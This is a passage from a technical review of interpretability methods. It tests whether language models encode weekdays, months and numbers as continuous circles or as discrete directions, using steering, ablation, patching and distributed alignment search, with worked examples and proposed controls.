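Engels and colleagues claimed that the weekday ring is continuous, and noted that their earlier plots had nothing between neighbouring days. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the ring. The activations for the early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay closer to the next. The plot shows only the part of each activation inside that plane, and they did not test whether this part affected the output.

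Gupta and colleagues found the same shift in Llama with sentences that gave a clock time and a day, but it was small. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If positions on the ring tracked time evenly through the week, each hour would span 2.1°, and 11pm would lie 24° past noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

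They then tested whether position on the ring affects the hour the model predicts, using 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". To calculate the predicted hour, they took 625 ways of writing a time, placed them on a 24-hour circle, and averaged them, weighting each by the model's probability for it.

| Change to the weekday token | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Up to halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
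| Random direction perpendicular to the ring, same length | Less than 0.03 hours |
| Off-ring difference between early and late phrases, same length | −1.8 hours (early), +1.1 hours (late) |

If the ring were a continuous clock, moving half a day along it should change the time by about 12 hours. The actual change was about a minute. The off-ring control shows that the experiment could have detected an effect. The model does represent the time of day at the weekday token, but in another direction.

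This is good evidence that Llama does not use the weekday ring as a clock. It is less direct evidence about Mistral, where Engels and colleagues saw the shift. A similar steering experiment on Mistral would settle whether it does.

### Uncertainty between two days

Points between Monday and Tuesday could instead represent doubt about the day. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts expressing five levels of confidence, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and recorded the layer 28 activations at the full stop.

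A model could represent an even split between two days in three simple ways. If doubt moves the activation around the ring, the activation should lie halfway between the days, at an unchanged distance from the centre. If the model averages the two days' centroids, the activation should also lie halfway between them, but 10%, 38% or 78% closer to the centre for days one, two or three steps apart. If the model keeps one day and weakens it, the activation should stay at that day's angle and move towards the centre.

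The measurements fit the last description best. At an even split, activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than at full confidence, and their angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76–95% of activations lay along that day's spoke. The researchers analysed the two groups separately because averaging them would have produced a false intermediate point.

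The test is most convincing for days that are not neighbours, but these are also the cases where a continuous ring was least plausible. A model that represented doubt by moving around the ring would confuse "Monday or Wednesday" with "Tuesday", which lies halfway between them. Only neighbouring days avoid this problem, and in five further sets of prompts with different wording, their groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

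### What natural text occupies

The previous two tests cover only the intermediate values the researchers thought of. To search more widely, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799.

Activations for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps between days at first appeared to be full. But some of this scatter might come from contexts shifting all seven days together. To check this, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven weekdays, then subtracted the mean of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared. Shifts common to all the days therefore account for about 87% of the original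 variance.

Subtracting the mean does not hide movement around the ring. If a context rotated all seven days by 10°, the rotation would remain.

The correction strongly affects any test of occupancy. If the scatter is equal in both dimensions of the plane, about a third of the uncorrected activations lie closer to another day's centroid than to their own. After the correction, fewer than 1% do. The uncorrected position is therefore a poor guide to the day in the text.

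Every excerpt ends in the name of a single day, so the search still leaves out words that refer to part of the week without naming a day, such as "weekend" or "midweek".

### A quantity with intermediate values

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are an unfavourable case for continuity because the concept is discrete. Sarfati and colleagues studied a continuous quantity in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and examined its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predicted probabilities closely matched the distribution. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so researchers can read its estimates of the mean and standard deviation directly from its output.

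One set of lists had means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100. Another had a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. The activations for each set formed a smooth curve. A researcher can generate a list with any mean, so natural inputs can occupy the points between the centroids here.

Sarfati and colleagues then steered last-layer activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. The output distribution was too wide by the time its mean reached 500 when they steered along a straight line. Its standard deviation stayed much closer to 100 when they followed a spline through the centroids.

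A straight line could have worked. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, the log-probability of the number x is

log p(x) = m·x/d² − x²/(2d²) + a term that is the same for every x

If d is fixed, this expression changes in proportion to m, so apart from the final normalisation, a model could change the mean by adding multiples of a single vector, as in the graded form of the linear hypothesis. The wider spread on the straight path is evidence that this model doesn't use this code.

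The evidence that points between the centroids are meaningful is weaker. The spline passes through the centroid for 500, so steering along it to 500 ends at a known state. The steering also took place at the last layer, where smooth changes are expected even between discrete states.

The middle of the straight path may also be meaningful, because there the path could pass through states that represent uncertainty about the mean. An equal mixture of the two distributions at its ends has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224, which would be a reasonable prediction when it is unclear which distribution applies. When the researchers switched a list abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, while its estimate of the mean adjusted much faster.

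Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether probe directions vary smoothly. They predicted the direction for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400, and reported that it closely matched the direction they had trained. But steering along interpolated probe directions kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. They also could not predict activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding a curved term for the mean to one for the standard deviation.

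An independent reproduction confirmed the curves, the advantage of the spline and the failure of the additive model, whose errors grew with distance from the starting point. It did not find the close match between predicted and trained probe directions, even with the original code. That match was the most direct evidence that values left out of the fit can be predicted from their neighbours, so this part of the case for continuity remains uncertain.

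### A procedure for testing intermediate points

The two studies are hard to compare because they differ in both concept and layer. Gupta and colleagues steered a discrete concept mainly at an early layer, while Sarfati and colleagues steered a continuous one at the last layer. A better experiment would test both kinds of concept at several layers of the same model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an intermediate value that prompts can express, and write the prompts before fitting the curve. For the lists of numbers, as for ages, leave out a wide block, such as all means between 400 and 600. Leaving out 425 alone would be a poor test, because an equal mixture of distributions with means of 400 and 450 has a standard deviation of 103, almost the same as a single distribution's 100.
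2. Find a token and an early layer where replacing one known value with another changes the output as expected. Keep that token fixed, and measure the effect at several later layers as well as in the output.
3. Collect natural activations for the intermediate value. Where possible, put all the known values into the same contexts and subtract each context's mean. Look for separate clusters before averaging, and check whether the held-out activations lie closer to the curve than to a straight line between its nearest fitted values.
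4. Steer to the intermediate point and compare the result with the natural intermediate prompts. A move to a known value should succeed. For comparison, use a random direction and an off-curve direction computed from the intermediate prompts, both with the same length as the movement along the curve.
5. Measure sensitivity in several directions at both known and intermediate points. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) provides a useful second measure, the smallest rotation that changes later activations by more than a set threshold. It keeps the activation's length constant, so a change in length cannot explain the result.

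The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pair of results, provided that the controls work.

| Natural intermediate inputs lie on the curve | Steering there at an early layer has an intermediate effect | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The code is continuous over the tested range |
| Yes | No | Later layers ignore the position or round it to a known value |
| No | Yes | The network responds smoothly to points that the tested inputs do not produce |
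| No | No | The curve joins discrete states, or the researcher chose the wrong intermediate value |

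## Removing and swapping parts of a representation

Ablation removes part of an activation, and patching replaces part of it with the same part from another run. Both can show how many directions a network needs to store a concept. For the seven days of the week, a graded line needs one direction, a circle needs two, and the orthogonal and hierarchical codes need six. The weekday figures in this section are again calculated from the ideal codes.

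### What one missing direction does to seven days

For a single direction v of length 1, the ablation formula given earlier becomes

h′ = h − (v·h − v·m)v

Here m is the average of the seven days.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, removing the axis at right angles to Monday leaves each day with only its position along the other axis. That position is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The days in each pair now share a position, so even a perfect reader can get only four of the seven days right.

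The result depends on which axis the researcher removes, however. If the researcher removes the axis that runs through Monday instead, the seven days keep seven different positions, at least 0.19 apart. Both axes have the same variance, so principal component analysis could return either one or any axis in between.

In the orthogonal code, removing Monday's direction moves only Monday's representation. In the hierarchical code, removing the contrast between the workday and weekend vectors leaves every refinement in place, so the days can still be told apart. Weekend status can then be inferred from the day itself, since Saturday always falls on the weekend.

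Except in the last column, the table's values are calculated with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. "Best reader" is a probe refitted after the ablation. The last column assumes that later layers still compare the activation with the original centroids.

| Code | Direction removed | Best reader before | Best reader after | Days later layers still name correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
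| Orthogonal | Monday's own | 96% | 91% | 7, but Monday only weakly |
| Hierarchical | Workday–weekend contrast | 97% | 96% | 7 |
| Circle | Axis at right angles to Monday | 85% | 44% | 2 |
| Circle | Axis through Monday | 85% | 49% | 2 |
| Graded line | The line | 92% | 14% | 1 |

The last two columns differ most for the circle. After the first ablation, a refitted probe can use any position along the remaining axis, but a network that reads the angle gets only two angles. It would output "Monday" for Monday, Tuesday and Sunday, and Thursday and Friday would tie for the other four days. A probe trained after an ablation can therefore overstate how much information the network can still use.

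Removing a general concept can also give misleading results. Researchers seldom know the pure contrast between "workday" and "weekend", so they usually remove the difference between the two group means. The means are then identical, so no linear yes/no probe can separate the groups perfectly, whatever code the network uses. A seven-way probe is a better check, because Saturday and Sunday stay distinct from the other days in every code except the graded line.

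Which errors a model makes after an ablation can be more informative than how many it makes. On the circle, the model should confuse particular pairs of days, while in the orthogonal code it should lose one day and keep the rest. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that silencing two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that track whether a sum is odd or even moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. If each answer had its own direction, there would be no reason for the neighbours to gain probability.

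### A damage curve and its controls

The result of a single ablation depends heavily on which direction the researcher removes, so a damage curve is more reliable. To make the curve, the researcher ranks the directions by how much the weekday centroids vary along them, removes one, then two, and so on up to six, and measures the damage each time. Ranking the directions on half of the prompts and measuring the damage on the other half keeps noise in the ranking from exaggerating the result.

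The table gives the share of the weekday spread that should remain. The mixture is the earlier code with half its power in the first Fourier mode and a quarter in each of the other two.

| Directions removed | Orthogonal | Hierarchical | Mixture | Circle | Graded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 56% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 45% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 34% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
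| 4 | 33% | 23% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 11% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the most useful for anyone who has seen a ring in a plot. Removing the plane of the ring merges all seven days if the code is a pure circle, but in the mixture the days remain between 0.89 and 1.25 apart, so they are still easy to distinguish.

Most ablation studies compare the chosen directions with random ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, six random directions contain on average 0.15% of the weekday spread, so removing them will do almost nothing and nearly any other choice will look important by comparison. Two other controls are harder to pass:

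- The researcher can remove random directions from within the six-dimensional space of the weekday centroids. Such a direction carries a sixth of the spread on average under every code. The top direction carries as much as that in the orthogonal code, 2.6 times as much in the hierarchical code, three times as much on the circle and six times as much on the line.
- Removing directions that vary equally strongly for an unrelated concept, such as the topic of the sentence, shows how much damage comes from the size of the edit.

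The replacement value also needs a control. Suppose every day's activation has the same component, twice the ring's radius, along a direction perpendicular to the ring's plane. Setting that component to zero moves each activation by that distance, although the component contains no information about the day. Mean ablation of the same direction leaves the activations unchanged. But mean ablation of the ring's plane moves every activation to the centre of the ring, where natural activations rarely lie, so some of the damage could still come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state.

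### When later layers compensate

An ablation that does no damage is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the ablated direction. The same information may be stored at another token, or it may have moved there before the ablation, as the starting day does in the middle layers of Mistral 7B. Later layers may also compensate for the loss, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect.

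Researchers can detect compensation by repeating the ablation while holding the outputs of later components at their values from the normal run. If the damage appears only when these outputs are held fixed, the later components were compensating. If it still doesn't appear, researchers can ablate the same concept at several layers and tokens at once.

It also helps to run the ablation in reverse and keep only the part that supposedly matters. *Arithmetic in the Wild* did both with 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, which shows that the rest of the network can't make up for their loss. Silencing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced accuracy only to 86%, so the 28 account for most of the MLP's contribution to addition. They probably leave out some neurons that handle large values, since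 most of the errors in the second experiment came from sums of two large numbers.

### Patching and interchange intervention accuracy

Patching replaces part of an activation with a value from another real run, rather than with an artificial average. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, copies part of the activation into a run on a base prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the base prompt asks for the month two months after April, and the source prompt asks for the month six months after October. If the researcher swaps only the part that stores the starting month, the answer should change from "June" to "December", which is two months after October.

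Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to swap. The subspace is spanned by the columns of a matrix R, which has k perpendicular columns of length 1, so RRᵀ replaces P in the patching formula. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R to make the predicted answer, here "December", as probable as possible. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new patches that produce the predicted answer.

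Because DAS searches for a subspace that works, it can overfit. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) fitted one direction to 16 examples and reached an IIA of 1.000 on them but only 0.688 on new ones. Its main results use 128 examples.

A high IIA also doesn't show the shape of a representation when k is large. For weekdays, *Arithmetic in the Wild* tried one to eight dimensions and reported the best result, which used eight, enough to hold the days under any code. That suits the paper's purpose of locating the information, but a test of geometry should plot IIA against k. The curve should level off at the number of dimensions the code needs.

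Patches that swap fewer dimensions work for only some pairs of days. On the circle, swapping the axis through Monday gives the right day for 15 of the 42 ordered pairs, and swapping the other axis does so for 10. In the orthogonal code, swapping the plane of the first Fourier mode works only for the 14 pairs of days three steps apart. Engels and colleagues considered defining multi-dimensional features based on the smallest subspace whose patches always transfer the answer, but they preferred a statistical definition because the patching definition requires a specific set of prompts.

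### One patch with four predictions

A one-dimensional patch can also distinguish the orthogonal code from the hierarchical one. The direction is the difference between the workday mean and the weekend mean, and the patch copies the component along it from a Saturday prompt into a Tuesday prompt. The scores below are dot products with each day's centroid.

| Code | Tuesday | Saturday | Sunday | Predicted answer |
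|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tuesday |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Saturday or Sunday, equally |
| Circle | 0.05 | 0.47 | 1.15 | Sunday, with Monday second at 0.96 |

On the graded line, the direction holds the whole position, so the patch simply turns Tuesday into Saturday.

The hierarchical prediction is the most distinctive. The patch carries over "weekend" but not which day of the weekend it was, so the model should give Saturday and Sunday similar probabilities. This requires the group vectors to be more than 0.55 times as long as the day vectors. If they are shorter, Tuesday's day vector outweighs the patch, and the model should still favor Tuesday.

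### Patching the weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues used patching to test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circular representations of weekdays and months to compute answers. They took the activation at the starting day or month, reduced it to its top five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a unit circle. They then moved the activation to the position of another day or month on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, in case backup circuits still carried the original day or month. They made 294 such changes for weekdays (49 questions, each with six other starting days) and 1,584 for months.

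In early layers, changing the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually had a larger effect than patching the top five principal components, but that comparison is biased towards the circle because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any trace of the original day.

A plane found by a sparse autoencoder also affected the model's answers. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference between the logits of the original and the new answer was −2.58 with the fitted circle and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane, where negative values favour the new answer. When the researchers applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the fitted plane stopped working (0.03), but the autoencoder's plane still worked (−2.32). The fit may have relied on details specific to layer 8.

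The size of the patch's effect distinguishes a circle from seven perpendicular directions better than whether the new day has the highest score. Averaging everything outside the plane makes the highest-score test easier to pass. The new day then scores highest even in the orthogonal code, because its nearest competitor in the plane is always a neighbour with a slightly lower score. If later layers read the day linearly, the effect of the patch, as a share of the effect of replacing the whole activation, is on average the share of the code that lies in the plane. That is one third for the orthogonal code, one half for the mixture and all of it for the circle. An effect that is "almost the same" therefore points to a code close to a circle, or to later layers that mostly ignore the code's other dimensions.

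Engels and colleagues also placed activations at 2,100 points in the plane, at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre. In layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended on the angle. This is good evidence against a graded line, but it doesn't exclude the mixture or the orthogonal code, because under either one, the highest-scoring day at any point in the plane would also be the day with the nearest angle.

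### Comparing numbers along single directions

A network can have a curve in its activations and still not use it for a particular task. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's activations for numbers form a curve, visible in the first and third principal components. But at layer 13, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a single direction along which a number's position grows roughly with its logarithm. Patching this direction alone changed the outcome of the comparison.

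The model processes the first number before it has seen the second, so it has to bring the two together. An attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the second number's token, where it lies along a direction v₁. The second number lies along v₂, which is nearly perpendicular to v₁ (their cosine is −0.08). The activation there contains

v₁f₁(first number) + v₂f₂(second number)

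where f₁ and f₂ are functions that grow with the number. Neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into one answer. Freezing 12 of the neurons greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane.

The patches transfer which of the two numbers is larger, but not its value. Patching activations from the pair 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10 made the model answer "3", because it now treated the first number as the larger. The table gives the IIA for this kind of change on 400 new examples, judged by the first digit of the answer.

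| Patch | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ alone | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v₂ alone | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| v₁ and v₂ as two rank-one patches | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂ as one rank-two patch | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole activation after layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that the two rank-one patches nearly match the rank-two patch, and therefore that the model adds the two numbers' representations. The match is closer for the second number than for the first. If they had made both patches at the same point in the network, simple algebra would guarantee that patching two perpendicular directions matches patching their plane. But they patched v₂ after layer 13 and v₁ in the attention head's output, so the layer could have combined them non-linearly.

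The different locations may also explain much of the remaining gap. Patching v₁ alone at the plane's location gives an IIA of 0.710, higher than the 0.675 for the two separate patches. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the numbers interact.

The researchers also set both coordinates in the plane to the averages for chosen numbers, using a grid of nine values for each. The probability that the model picked the first number changed across the grid roughly as a comparison of the two numbers requires. This is stronger evidence for the plane than IIA alone, because a patch that always pushed the answer one way would not produce this pattern.

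These results are consistent with the curve being real, because comparing two numbers requires only their order, and any direction along which the curve keeps rising preserves that order. The days of the week have no such direction because they lie on a circle. Hindupur and colleagues therefore limit their claim to ordered concepts that don't repeat. They also claim only that these directions are sufficient, since the model might be able to compare numbers without them.

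### Counting characters and adding months

Other tasks depend on distance as well as order. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters remain before the edge. Attention heads "twist" the curve of character counts to estimate this distance. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles so that a linear boundary separates breaking the line from continuing it. Causal interventions supported this account, and the paper also identified character sequences that disrupt the count.

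So the curve is part of the computation here, although the final decision is linear. A full description of the mechanism needs to include both the curve and the linear boundary.

In a third case, *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied weekday and month sums in Llama-3.1-8B and found the familiar circle at the token for the starting day. At the last token, patching either the starting day or the offset just before the MLP in layer 18 gave an IIA above 95%. After that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The model had evidently combined the start and the offset by then, but a probe found no reliable circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

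What the model computes in between is an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later turns 14 into February. The researchers tested this by patching between tasks:

- They patched the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model should then answer "February". Patches of this kind gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.
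- They patched the activation from "six months after August" into an addition problem, and the model should answer "14". It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if we count answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month.

The second experiment distinguishes the two accounts especially well. After the patch, sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September, which has only one place on a circle of months. When the model had answered a question about months wrongly, the patch still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of these errors occur when the model converts the sum back into a month.

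The sum itself involves circles for numbers, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, not every 7 or 12. The researchers located these circles with probes trained only on addition and used them to steer the answers to questions about weekdays, months and hours. They had to use ten times the circles' natural radius, which suggests that these circles alone don't fully determine the answer.

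These findings are compatible with the patching results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day in early layers. A model can store the starting day on one kind of circle, do the addition on a different set of circles, and then represent the answer on the first kind. But the findings count against the idea that Llama computes the answer by rotating around a seven-day ring. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied only Llama, so whether Mistral computes it that way remains open.

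A claim about a representation's geometry therefore needs to specify the task as well as the model and layer. Qwen can represent numbers on a curve and still compare them along a line, and only the second fact predicts how a patch will affect a comparison.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching only the direction u in Qwen gives an IIA of 0.940, but patching the whole activation at the same token and layer gives only 0.072. This is odd because the whole activation includes everything that lies along u.

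Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching one part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, then for small changes the separate effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part's effect can exceed that total only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. The part need not be a cleaner representation of the concept.

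For example, suppose two-dimensional source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole difference raises the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21, because the patch also moves the activation along the second coordinate, where the source and base are the same. Patching only the perpendicular direction moves the activation back along the second coordinate and lowers the output by 0.21.

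DAS with its usual objective tends to find such directions because the objective always rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, patching along the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximizing the effect. In middle layers, DAS found effects even where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

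Their findings weaken the evidence from u, which Hindupur and colleagues trained in the usual way. The evidence from the plane of v₁ and v₂ is stronger, because the plane's IIA stays just below that of the whole activation and v₂ is a principal component, which was not trained for its effect. The researchers chose a principal component because the direction DAS learned partly encoded the result of the comparison instead of the second number. The weekday circle is also less open to this criticism, because Engels and colleagues fitted it to labels rather than to the effect of the patch, and patching it did not have a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

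A patch can also mislead when its effect is no larger than that of patching the whole representation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network with three hidden units. In a simple version, an input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but its pathway is dormant because it stays at 0 for every input.

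Suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the first two units, from a source with x = 1 into a base with x = 0. The activation becomes (½, ½, 0) and the output becomes 1, the same output as patching the third unit. The patch used a difference in the unread unit to switch on the dormant one. Comparing it with a patch of the whole activation wouldn't reveal the problem, because that patch also gives 1.

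The paper proposes two checks that do reveal it:

- Remove the part of the direction that the output doesn't read, and patch what remains. In the example, this leaves the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would be evidence against the illusion.
- Compare how much natural activations vary along the two parts. A part that hardly varies but has a strong effect is suspicious.

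The first check is easiest when only one weight matrix reads the activation, because we can then use algebra to find the part that the matrix doesn't read. The second check is more practical for the residual stream, because many later components read it.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret real cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues dispute that one published example involves a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz themselves treat the illusion as an extreme case of the same geometry. If the output in their example depended only on the second coordinate, patching the whole difference would have no effect, but patching the halfway direction would raise the output by ½.

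Another response is to choose the subspace without using patching effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) rotates the activation space and divides it into subspaces so that each activation has a close neighbour within every subspace. Values that exclude each other, such as Monday and Tuesday, should then end up in the same subspace. In five tests on GPT-2 Small, patching effects were more concentrated in a few of these subspaces than in subspaces from a random rotation (0.71 compared with 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1). This method can suggest which subspace encodes the weekday, but the shape within that subspace would still need a separate test.

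### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation before it swaps coordinates, and a rotation is a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also tests curved maps, which seem a natural choice if concepts can lie on curves. Sufficiently complex maps matched an algorithm almost perfectly to every network tested, including networks that couldn't perform the task. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained network.

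The seven days show why so much freedom is a problem. A flexible map can carry any seven distinct points to any other seven. An experimenter could use one to straighten the circle into a line or spread it into seven perpendicular directions, swap a coordinate there, and map the result back. All four codes would then pass the same patching test with an IIA of 100%, because the geometry would come from the map rather than the network.

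One reply is to keep the map linear, as DAS does. This helps, and it is compatible with the manifold hypothesis, because a linear method can find the plane that contains a circle. But keeping the map linear is an assumption about how the network stores concepts, and a good result can't justify it afterwards. Tanyel and Ayvaz also quote the same critique's observation that linear maps can "sometimes achieve IIA higher than the DNN's accuracy", so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

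To address this critique, researchers can fit the same kind of map to a control network that is untrained or fails the task. GPT-2 is convenient for weekday sums because it has the ring but answers at about chance level. If a map reaches a high IIA for the answer in GPT-2, the same score in Mistral is no evidence that Mistral computes the answer as the algorithm describes.

As a further control, a researcher can fit the map without any prompts about Thursday and then patch Thursday in. If the days lie on a true circle, the plane fitted to the other six already contains Thursday. A map that has only memorised where those six days should go would place the seventh correctly only by chance. In the orthogonal code, a subspace fitted to the other six days leaves out most of Thursday's own direction, so the patch should fail even though the original fit was perfect.

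## Combining the tests and scoring the hypotheses

Patching the difference between workdays and the weekend gives a different answer under each of the four ideal weekday codes. But a real model may match none of these codes, and a single surprising answer could come from a poorly chosen layer or an unnatural activation. A study therefore needs several tests, and the researcher must decide how to weigh them before seeing any results. The figures for ideal codes are calculated, not measured.

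### A protocol for one study

1. Fix the claim: the model, layer, token, feature, data and permitted changes of coordinates.
2. Choose a concept whose values can distinguish the hypotheses.
3. Write down what each hypothesis predicts for each test, and which results would be inconclusive.
4. Run every test on activations with a known code, to find out how often it names the right one.
5. Choose the layer and steering strength on one set of prompts, and run the tests on another.
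6. Compare the centroids. This needs only recorded activations and can already count against a line or seven unrelated directions.
7. Replace the whole activation with one for another concept value. If the answer doesn't change, choose another layer or token.
8. Run the interventions on which the hypotheses disagree, such as repeated addition, the straight path with its distance from the centre restored, and patches of single directions.
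9. Score each hypothesis on interventions that played no part in fitting it, then repeat the study in other models.

Some concepts have too few values to separate the hypotheses. Two values always lie on a line. Three values spaced evenly around a circle form an equilateral triangle, and so do three perpendicular vectors of equal length. The circle and the orthogonal code first differ with four values, which form a square on the circle and a regular tetrahedron in the orthogonal code.

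Cyclic concepts are good for testing the graded line, tree-like concepts let the researcher hold out whole branches, and continuous quantities have intermediate values. Calendar dates offer all three, because they run in a cycle, fall into months and seasons, and have intermediate values, such as 16 January between 1 January and 1 February.

Shih and colleagues followed the fifth step by choosing the task, layer and steering strength on separate calibration data. They chose settings with a strong effect, so their results show how steering works when it succeeds but don't measure how often it does. When there are few prompts, researchers can use cross-fitting to avoid setting any aside. *Represented but misread* (2026) used seven-fold cross-fitting, in which the steering direction for each text came only from other groups of sources.

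### Calibrating the tests on planted codes

To see how a test performs with realistic noise, the researcher can take real activations, subtract each day's centroid and add the vectors of a known code, scaled to the same total spread. Repeating this for every code shows how often the test identifies the right one. If it is right in 95 of 100 datasets made this way, its true accuracy is probably between 89% and 98%.

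The table shows the calibration of three simple rules, assuming weak noise in many dimensions. The first rule reports a circle if the shortest closed tour through the centroids visits the days in calendar order. The second reports a hierarchy if Saturday is farther than Monday from the mean of Tuesday to Friday, and the third does so only if it is at least 30% farther. The mixture has half its power in the first Fourier mode and a quarter in each of the others.

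| Planted code | Calendar tour: reports a circle | Saturday farther: reports a hierarchy | Saturday 30% farther: reports a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.3% | 50% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixture | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Circle | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Graded line | Almost 0% | 50% | 0% |

The tour detects cyclic order but also classifies the mixture as a circle every time. The second rule finds a hierarchy in half of the datasets that have none, because noise alone determines which of two equal distances measures longer. Requiring the difference to exceed a threshold removes these errors. Stronger noise would lower the success rates, and planting known structures in noisier data shows by how much.

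Planted activations can't calibrate steering or patching, because the model's later layers weren't trained to use them. For these tests, the researcher can train a small model and freeze its input vectors for the seven days in the chosen arrangement. Even with the geometry fixed, the network can treat seven points on a circle as seven unrelated labels, so a test of continuity also needs training examples with intermediate values.

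Published benchmarks cover parts of this design. Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 shapes and knew which latents belonged to each, so they could check the groups that the Ising couplings produced. Their benchmark contains straight and curved features but no trees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted features with hierarchy, correlation and superposition. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used a version with 16,384 random directions, some arranged in four levels, to check whether common quality scores track how well an autoencoder recovers the planted features. Random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a child feature that fires with its parent produces roughly the hierarchical code. But every planted feature is a direction, so this benchmark can't show whether a test detects a curve. Both benchmarks were built to evaluate autoencoders, so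 a researcher would have to adapt them to calibrate the other tests.

### Why a good fit favours flexible models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that autoencoders based on matching pursuit reconstructed activations better by exploiting superposition noise, without learning the planted features. Similarly, a more flexible hypothesis about geometry fits better whether or not it is true.

In a model with activations of 4,096 dimensions, seven free vectors require 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 numbers. A circle with free angles requires a centre, two vectors for its plane and seven angles:

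3 × 4,096 + 7 = 12,295

Since seven free vectors fit any seven centroids exactly, the circle can never fit them better.

The hierarchical hypothesis is just as flexible if the researcher may choose any parent vector. Suppose the five workday centroids are linearly independent, and p is the point closest to zero in the affine subspace that passes through them. Subtracting p from any of the centroids gives a vector perpendicular to p, so using p as the "workday" vector makes the right angles exact.

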